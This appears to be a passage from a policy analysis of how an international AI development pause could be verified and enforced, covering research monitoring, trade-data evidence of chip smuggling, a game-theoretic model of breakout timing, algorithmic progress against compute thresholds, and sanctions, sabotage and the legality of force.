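Research is harder to monitor than training because it needs less equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, and eight is half the size of the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would require owners to declare. But some ideas work only at large scale, and researchers need more chips to test those, which makes the researchers easier to detect.

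The researchers are easier to find than the equipment. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. Governments could track where they work, and inspectors could interview them. Scher catalogs 28 possible tools, including resident auditors, international search warrants and software that monitors work computers. Resident auditors have a precedent in the United States, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

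Whistleblowers are among the most promising of these tools, because many people in a large secret project could expose it. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people would have a 99 percent chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18 percent for a project with 20 people. Scher suggests offering rewards, anonymity and asylum for whistleblowers' families. Asylum would matter especially in China, where exposing a state project would be extremely dangerous.

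Automated research weakens these tools. A government that used AI to do most of the work could run a project with 20 people instead of 500. Copies of an AI leave no job changes to track, and inspectors cannot interview copies they do not know exist. The project would mainly need chips and a capable model, so the search for secret researchers would become another search for secret data centers, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

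Automation would let inspectors at declared sites screen everything an AI wrote for signs of forbidden research, and people would probably object less to this than to having their own messages read. Another AI could do the screening and report only suspected violations, which would protect most trade secrets. But both sides would have to trust that AI, and someone might find a way to trick it.

Inspectors could also review large training runs for methods that nobody had published or declared. A secret laboratory might make a discovery on a few chips, but it would want to use it on a large cluster. If all large clusters were under inspection, the unfamiliar method would reveal the laboratory's work. This would not stop a state that also had a large secret cluster.

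Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. A government could, however, misuse interviews, search warrants and monitoring software to persecute its critics or suppress legitimate research, and cite the treaty as justification.

### What can outsiders check without permission?

Outsiders can already check some things without asking Washington or Beijing, because any state or organization can buy satellite images. Epoch AI has combined such images with building permits and company documents to locate data centers that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It can name the owners of more than three quarters of the world total, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but that does not show where the chips are or what they are used for.

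Trade records can also reveal diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers smuggling a possible explanation for the gap in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used customs data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. Outsiders also depend on governments to keep publishing such records, and Beijing could stop.

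Smaller states can do more because they can physically inspect shipments. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer components at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another case in October. That shipment was worth less than half a percent of the gap in the trade records.

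Taiwan and South Korea could learn more than Malaysia could by requiring their factories to report every AI chip and memory stack they make. They could also require buyers, as a condition of sale, to register the chips and accept location checks. Unlike American export controls, these rules would cover American buyers as well as Chinese ones. They would not cover chips that China makes entirely at home, and Washington might retaliate against the countries that imposed the rules.

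Companies can choose to let outsiders inspect them. Anthropic and OpenAI already give embedded evaluators access, but nobody has comparable access to Chinese developers or to either government's secret projects. Under a bottom-up agreement, outside inspectors could therefore learn roughly how many chips exist, who bought most of them and where the largest data centers are, but they would need the owner's cooperation to learn what the chips are doing.

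An imposed regime has similar limits. The United States can demand location data for the chips it exports, but it cannot send inspectors into Chinese data centers. China, in turn, learns nothing about American training runs. Only a negotiated regime could put inspectors inside both countries' data centers.

Outside evidence would still be useful under a negotiated treaty, because inspectors need to know where to look. A satellite image or a tip from a customs officer could justify a surprise inspection, but under the MIRI draft either great power could refuse one. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

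## How long would an agreement hold as technology advances?

Inspectors who could catch a cheater in time at the start of a pause might be too slow two years later. Countries would probably keep building data centers, and researchers would keep finding ways to train AI with less compute. A state that broke the agreement would then need less and less time to build the AI it bans.

### A clock that starts with the pause

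The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. The follower can advance through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month it gains

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap that learning closes in a month.

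If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows, so it slows down. With a constant research speed, the number of months it needs to catch up is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If research speed stayed constant, the follower would at first get about 80 percent of its progress from learning and close about 13 percent of the gap each month.

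In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only once a year. The gap in capability stays the same while both comply, but a country that breaks out later has more chips to use.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring (racing is worth 1) |
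|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

A treaty that promised to detect cheating within ten months would work at first. But if the follower began a breakout a year into the pause, it would overtake the leader more than a month before the warning came.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

The last column comes from a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 for a successful breakout. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors detect a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country can respond in time if they detect it within w months. The chance of this is 1 − e^(−mw). If it happens, the other country resumes development and both get 1, as if they had raced.

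Cheating does not pay if

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w

where B, C and R are the payoffs from a breakout, cooperation and a race. With Gan's numbers the logarithm is 0.383, so halving the response window doubles the monitoring that the countries need. But they will not pay any price for it. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and each unit of m costs 27, so neither will accept more than about 0.056 detections a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this critical window after 18.9 months, and the agreement stops being worth its cost.

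Deterring a breakout is also easier than preventing one. At the lowest rate of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout that began on the first day would have about an even chance of success. A government that could not accept that risk would refuse the agreement.

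| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
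| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which makes cooperation more valuable. Both countries will then give up more to protect it and have less reason to cheat. In the result for cheaper monitoring, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8. The game stops applying then because Gan's pause, due to end after 36 months, would end before a breakout could succeed.

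### Why near-equals have less time

A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of its own chips does not. If it had as much compute as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries were already equal, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. The time left to respond would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead were enough, cooperation would never be worthwhile.

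China may be closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to the leader. The follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, whereas China has about 14 percent as much AI compute as the United States. If China used its chips for research as well as the United States does, Gan's results for more similar rivals suggest that cooperation would stop being worthwhile somewhere between months 2.5 and 8. This comparison is rough, but it shows why Washington would want to keep its chip controls during a pause.

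### How far to trust the dates

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The follower's lag, its catch-up time, and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and acknowledges having no evidence for how much the countries value survival and control. The assumption that compute quadruples every year is better supported by recent trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

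The definition of a successful breakout also matters. Gan treats a breakout as decisive when the follower overtakes the stopped leader. But in the main example, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead, for instance to attack.

Greater danger does not always strengthen the agreement. When Gan uses the model's own estimates, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month pause has a 2.3 percent chance. At those odds the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race, so its threat to restart lacks the credibility that Barrett's test requires. Safety research makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after about six months. Cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

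The model leaves out false alarms, which would make an agreement harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier. It includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. It also assumes that a pause does not affect investment in chips. But companies might buy fewer chips during a pause, and a treaty could cap production, as the MIRI draft allows. The follower's catch-up time falls because compute grows, so it would stop falling if that growth stopped.

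The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. The finding that the response window shrinks is more reliable, because the window was shorter after two years in every variation Gan tested that started with one.

### What could go wrong before anyone signs

Gan counts time from the start of a pause, but governments could lose the ability to impose one before then. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this could happen. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, so the analysis assumes a similar regime.

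| Development | Why it would weaken a limit on AI | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners | Inspectors cannot find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Dangerous training needs less compute | Almost impossible |
| Training works across many small sites | Each site can stay below the limit | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
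| Someone releases a dangerous model | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint costs more and loses public support | With difficulty |
| States refuse inspection | Rivals cannot trust each other's restraint | Yes |

These developments make each other worse. Better algorithms, for example, make every smuggled chip more useful to a cheater. Distributed training would let someone train a model on small clusters connected over the internet. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might hide that traffic.

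Political dependence on AI is less certain to make restraint harder. Companies are investing in data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and they lobby against regulation. But Barnett notes that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. Letting people keep the models they already use would also make a halt easier to accept.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of these changes and advises governments to act early. That advice makes sense for modest preparations, such as registering chips. The uncertainty is a weaker argument for an immediate halt, because not knowing where the danger begins does not show that it is near.

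### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Once the compute needed for the same capability has fallen a hundredfold, a developer could train the dangerous model without crossing the limit. That would take about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, or about 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold each year.

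Another hundredfold fall would reduce the compute needed to train the model to 10²² FLOP. The small clusters that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared could easily supply that much. Reaching that level would take 8.4 years from today at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to police smaller clusters and a larger number of harmless projects.

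The two rates come from different measurements. An older study found the threefold rate in data from 2012 to 2023, counting only the main training run. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included training done after that run. Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute needed to match a given benchmark score had fallen. The weighted average was roughly sixtyfold a year, and the median was sixteenfold. But the method is very noisy, with rates for individual scores ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher forecast a twentyfold rate for the following year.

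Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the hundredfold margin would last two years. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same, which suggests that much of the progress comes from better data.

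Scher's estimate measures how quickly developers can match what another model has already done, which they can do partly by training a small model on a stronger one's output. A halt would leave them with no new, stronger models to learn from, so progress might be slower than these figures suggest if a treaty were signed before anyone had built a dangerous model.

A compute limit might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, small hidden clusters would benefit less from new methods than the yearly averages imply. But the evidence is thin, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

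Limits on research would slow the technological progress itself. If they slowed it to a tenth of its usual speed, the hundredfold margin would last 42 years instead of 4.2, or, if progress is usually faster, 11 years instead of 1.1. Scher's guess about a criminal ban implies that research effort would fall by at least 90%, but progress might fall by less. Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

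### Once a dangerous model is public

A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up only about a terabyte. Once a dangerous model was public, a ban on training would no longer protect anyone from it. Governments would then have to control what people ran on small clusters everywhere, which Barnett considers effectively impossible.

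Open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by months. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January at four months and the lag in hacking ability at six to seven. The collection also includes a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

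If those lags held, the public could download a model with a dangerous hacking ability about half a year after that ability first appeared in a closed model. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Negotiators would therefore need a rule on open release even if they could not yet agree to limit training. China would have to accept that rule, because most of the leading open models are Chinese.

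### Can either route move fast enough?

AI was advancing unusually quickly in late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50 percent success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. They measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed the estimated doubling rate by less than 10 percent, though the task lengths were less certain. If the trend continued, AI would handle tasks about ten times as long by November 2027, when Britain would host the G20.

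AI may be speeding this up by contributing to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, according to a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will later slow it down. A cap on chips would be more useful if compute does become the constraint.

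At this pace, a compute threshold that campaigners chose now for a bottom-up treaty could be useless by the time governments ratified the treaty. The landmine campaign took five years from its founding to a signed ban, and mines did not become much easier to make in that time. Over the next five years, a threefold annual improvement would cut the compute for a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to about 4 × 10²³. A tenfold annual improvement would cut it to 10²¹, below the level at which the MIRI draft requires even a permit.

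Supporters of the bottom-up route can slow some of these trends without a treaty. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and funding better monitoring. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could begin much of this themselves. Another suggestion is to rent computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips. This would keep the chips in large data centers but give cloud companies more control over who can build AI.

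Washington and Beijing could sign an agreement much faster, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline. But building the tools to verify an agreement takes longer than negotiating it. If the two governments waited until most AI chips had secure counters, they might wait until 2032 or later, and better algorithms would weaken their limit just as they would weaken one that came from campaigners. If they started at once with cruder checks, Gan's example suggests the agreement might stop being worthwhile long before the five-year pause in Plan A ended.

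A short first pause would fit these timescales better than a long one. The two governments could count chips, cap the growth of compute and switch off machines that inspectors could not check, although they would lose the income from those machines. They could then renew the pause only if detection had become faster or cheaper. They could also let a technical body lower the training limit between renewals.

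## What could be done to a state that refuses or cheats?

Inspectors can catch a state cheating, but other governments have to decide how to respond. Their options range from withdrawing aid to bombing a data center. Most of these have worked against a smaller country at least once. None has clearly made a nuclear-armed great power give up a technology it considered vital.

| Consequence | Who could impose it | Most vulnerable target | Evidence |
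|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | Treaty members | States without their own chips | Aid and trade helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol |
| Exposure | Inspectors, journalists, any government | States that value their reputation | China closed illegal CFC-11 producers; the Soviet Union denied its germ program |
| Chip and cloud limits | The United States and the other chip-supplying countries | States that import chips | Slowed China but did not stop it |
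| Sanctions | Large economies acting together | Small economies that depend on trade | Iran accepted nuclear limits in 2015; North Korea kept its bombs |
| Resumed development | A rival of similar strength | The other great power | The United States resumed nuclear tests in 1961, after the Soviet Union did |
| Sabotage | States with skilled cyber forces | Projects at a few known sites | Delayed Iran's uranium enrichment |
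| Force | Strong military powers | States without nuclear weapons | Ended Syria's reactor project; drove Iraq's program into hiding |

The first two measures are the easiest to take. Exposure can also make stronger pressure possible. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment the next year, under European pressure and with American troops in neighboring Iraq, but resumed it in 2006.

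### What chip controls did to China

American limits on chip sales to China are the longest-running test of a penalty aimed at AI. Washington has changed them often (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026; Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*; Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Required licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips |
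| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
| May 2025 | Declined to enforce parts of a January rule on chip sales worldwide |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Announced sales of the better H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Began judging H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming denial |
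| November 2026 | Restricted computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Export controls on AI chips have probably slowed China, which has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but chips are still smuggled in. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That much power could run about 1.5 million H100s, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025, though SemiAnalysis may also have counted later shipments.

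The controls are weaker evidence about whether a penalty can make a state obey a rule. The United States never offered to lift them if China limited its AI, and it loosened and tightened them for other reasons, including trade. China has therefore had no reason to think that limiting its AI would get them eased. A country that already cannot buy the best chips also has less to lose by cheating. To turn the controls into a penalty for breaking a treaty, the United States would have to sell China more chips first and then threaten to stop, and China could keep using the chips it had already received.

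Rented computing power is easier to take away, because the cloud company keeps the chips. Under the November rule, cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off the Chinese customers the rule covers. By early December, SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the rule had delayed or canceled. The effect was quick, but much of the cost falls on the cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move more of their training to China.

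### When sanctions change a government's mind

Scholars disagree about how often economic sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of 204 cases. Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of their list and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes, because in most of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had not given in.

Sanctions on Iran, the most relevant success, worked while the great powers were united and Iran could expect relief for complying. From 2012, American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. In 2015 Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to accept closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. All five permanent members of the Security Council backed the deal. The United States left it in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began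 exceeding the limits the following year.

Economic penalties have a poor record against great powers. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but the Russian economy shrank only slightly, grew again in 2023, and kept supplying the war in Ukraine. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China responded with tariffs of 125 percent and limits on rare earth exports, and within five weeks both countries had agreed to cut their tariffs sharply. The middle powers' plan for rising penalties would have to succeed where much larger economies have failed.

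### Can a coalition restrain countries that stay out?

A treaty could fail if a country outside it built superintelligence. MIRI argues that members could prevent this if they controlled the chip supply. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips or the machines to make them, and the chips they already had would wear out. They could not secretly rent computing power from members either, because inspectors would monitor every large cluster. Members would also apply their research ban to citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved away to continue the work would risk arrest.

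MIRI would combine these restrictions with rewards. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. Members would close their markets to AI services from countries that stayed out.

The argument is strong if China is a member but much weaker otherwise. The chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, could in theory repeat Grok 4's training run in about 17 days. Even if the run took much longer in practice, a coalition without China could not keep China below any proposed limit. MIRI accepts that China has to join.

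The other weakness is that better algorithms could make up for a lack of chips. MIRI thinks this would take a country with few chips many years of research. The faster estimates of algorithmic progress suggest it could take less time, particularly if the country could copy published methods.

MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. With superintelligence, one such failure could be fatal, so MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) says coalition members must defeat forbidden projects, not just deter them. It compares the members to the Allies of the Second World War, who put aside their rivalries to fight a common enemy. But the Allies could see that enemy's armies, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat.

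### Restarting the race

If one great power broke an agreement, the other could resume its own AI development without anyone's permission. The cheater would then lose the benefit of its rival's restraint.

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks later, but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere. The likely American response had not deterred Moscow, though the two countries agreed to a partial test ban in 1963. An AI developer that had dismissed its researchers could be similarly slow to restart, and Gan's model suggests that a pause becomes harder to sustain when restarting takes longer.

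### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a harsher form of deterrence. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, although that doctrine relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack rather than on preemption.

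Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centers or power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to make such threats whether or not anyone plans for them. To reduce the danger, they propose that governments explain the steps in advance, build data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but adds that they are stable only if each side can see and disable the other's projects.

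Critics' first objection is that nobody can say what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully autonomous AI research as the trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that developers approach full autonomy gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify a strike. A rival would have to decide what share of research AI may lead, then measure that share from abroad. At Anthropic, the share rose quickly in 2026. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is an unmistakable attack.

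Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. They also expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But cyberattacks on a whole power grid are rare, while AI companies automate more of their research every month, so both countries would constantly be close to an unclear limit.

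Hidden or protected sites are a second problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take a developer time and money. This is convincing for today's biggest sites, but inspectors might never find a secret one with 10,000 H100s. Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they could restart from the last good one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, and that a state which rejects inspection and fortifies its data centers reveals its intentions.

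The threat to destroy a state's AI project may also be too weak to deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so a state might as well go ahead. The rival could also threaten other targets, but that brings both countries closer to war.

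Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself, and that states would consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are partly right, but a false alarm would be more dangerous if states had prepared to attack each other's data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that escalation is a risk both with deterrence and in an open race. It predicts that deterrence will work only if the key states already believe in it, and only until better hardware and algorithms undermine it.

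Two proposals from RAND, an American research institute, rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that it would have less reason to panic. A later "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM would gather most frontier compute in a few international facilities and give every member state ways to halt dangerous work there. This would make an attack less necessary, but a member could also threaten to halt work as blackmail.

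### Bombing a data center

Data centers are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the sites went offline, disrupting banking and payments. Georgia Tech calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers. The strikes achieved little beyond disruption. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to frighten the Gulf states out of building AI.

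Strikes on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret weapons program, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. An AI project would be easier to move than a reactor, since its staff could restart from a copy of the model if they had other chips.

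### What the law allows

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force to keep the peace, and Article 51 protects a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this right covers an attack that is about to happen, but few extend it to a danger that might appear later. Israel claimed self-defense after bombing Osirak, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

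Training an AI model is even harder to treat as an armed attack, because the developer may intend no harm and the model may turn out to be safe. The MIRI draft nevertheless relies on Article 51. The draft's twelfth article would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a state, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence showed that it was developing superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware.

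Scher and colleagues limit this power. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state its target and what would end the attack. The attacker may not seize territory or change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate.

The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part of the treaty. If an American missile hit a data center in Inner Mongolia, Beijing would probably retaliate, even if it had signed that promise years earlier. The treaty's Executive Council would review the attack, but Washington could apparently block any finding against itself. A treaty also cannot remove the UN Charter's protection against force from countries that never joined the treaty. Governments could not lawfully bomb a country into joining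 either, because the Vienna Convention voids a treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force.

The Security Council could make an attack lawful by authorizing it, but any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the authorization. A permanent member has to abstain from some votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The Council could therefore act against a small country that all five wanted to stop, but not against China or the United States.

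### Who can compel whom

Great powers can compel weak states, but they can only deter or persuade each other. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first bomb test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered doing so in 1969, but neither country went ahead. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian nuclear-capable bombers at their bases in June 2025, but Russia kept fighting.

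Under a bottom-up agreement, middle powers can penalize Washington and Beijing for refusing, but they cannot force either to comply. Their penalties are more likely to work when they support terms that a great power could accept for its own reasons. Middle powers could enforce rules more effectively on smaller states, provided the great powers did not supply those states with chips.

The United States and China could compel almost every other state to follow a regime they negotiated, because together they could cut an outsider off from chips and markets. To hold each other to the agreement, they would have to rely on fear of a renewed race or of sabotage. Each would therefore want to keep enough chips and staff to restart quickly, even though keeping them would also make it easier to break out of the agreement.

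An American-led regime without China's consent could bind countries that depend on American chips and protection. It could slow China, as export controls have, but the United States would have no safe way to make China stop.
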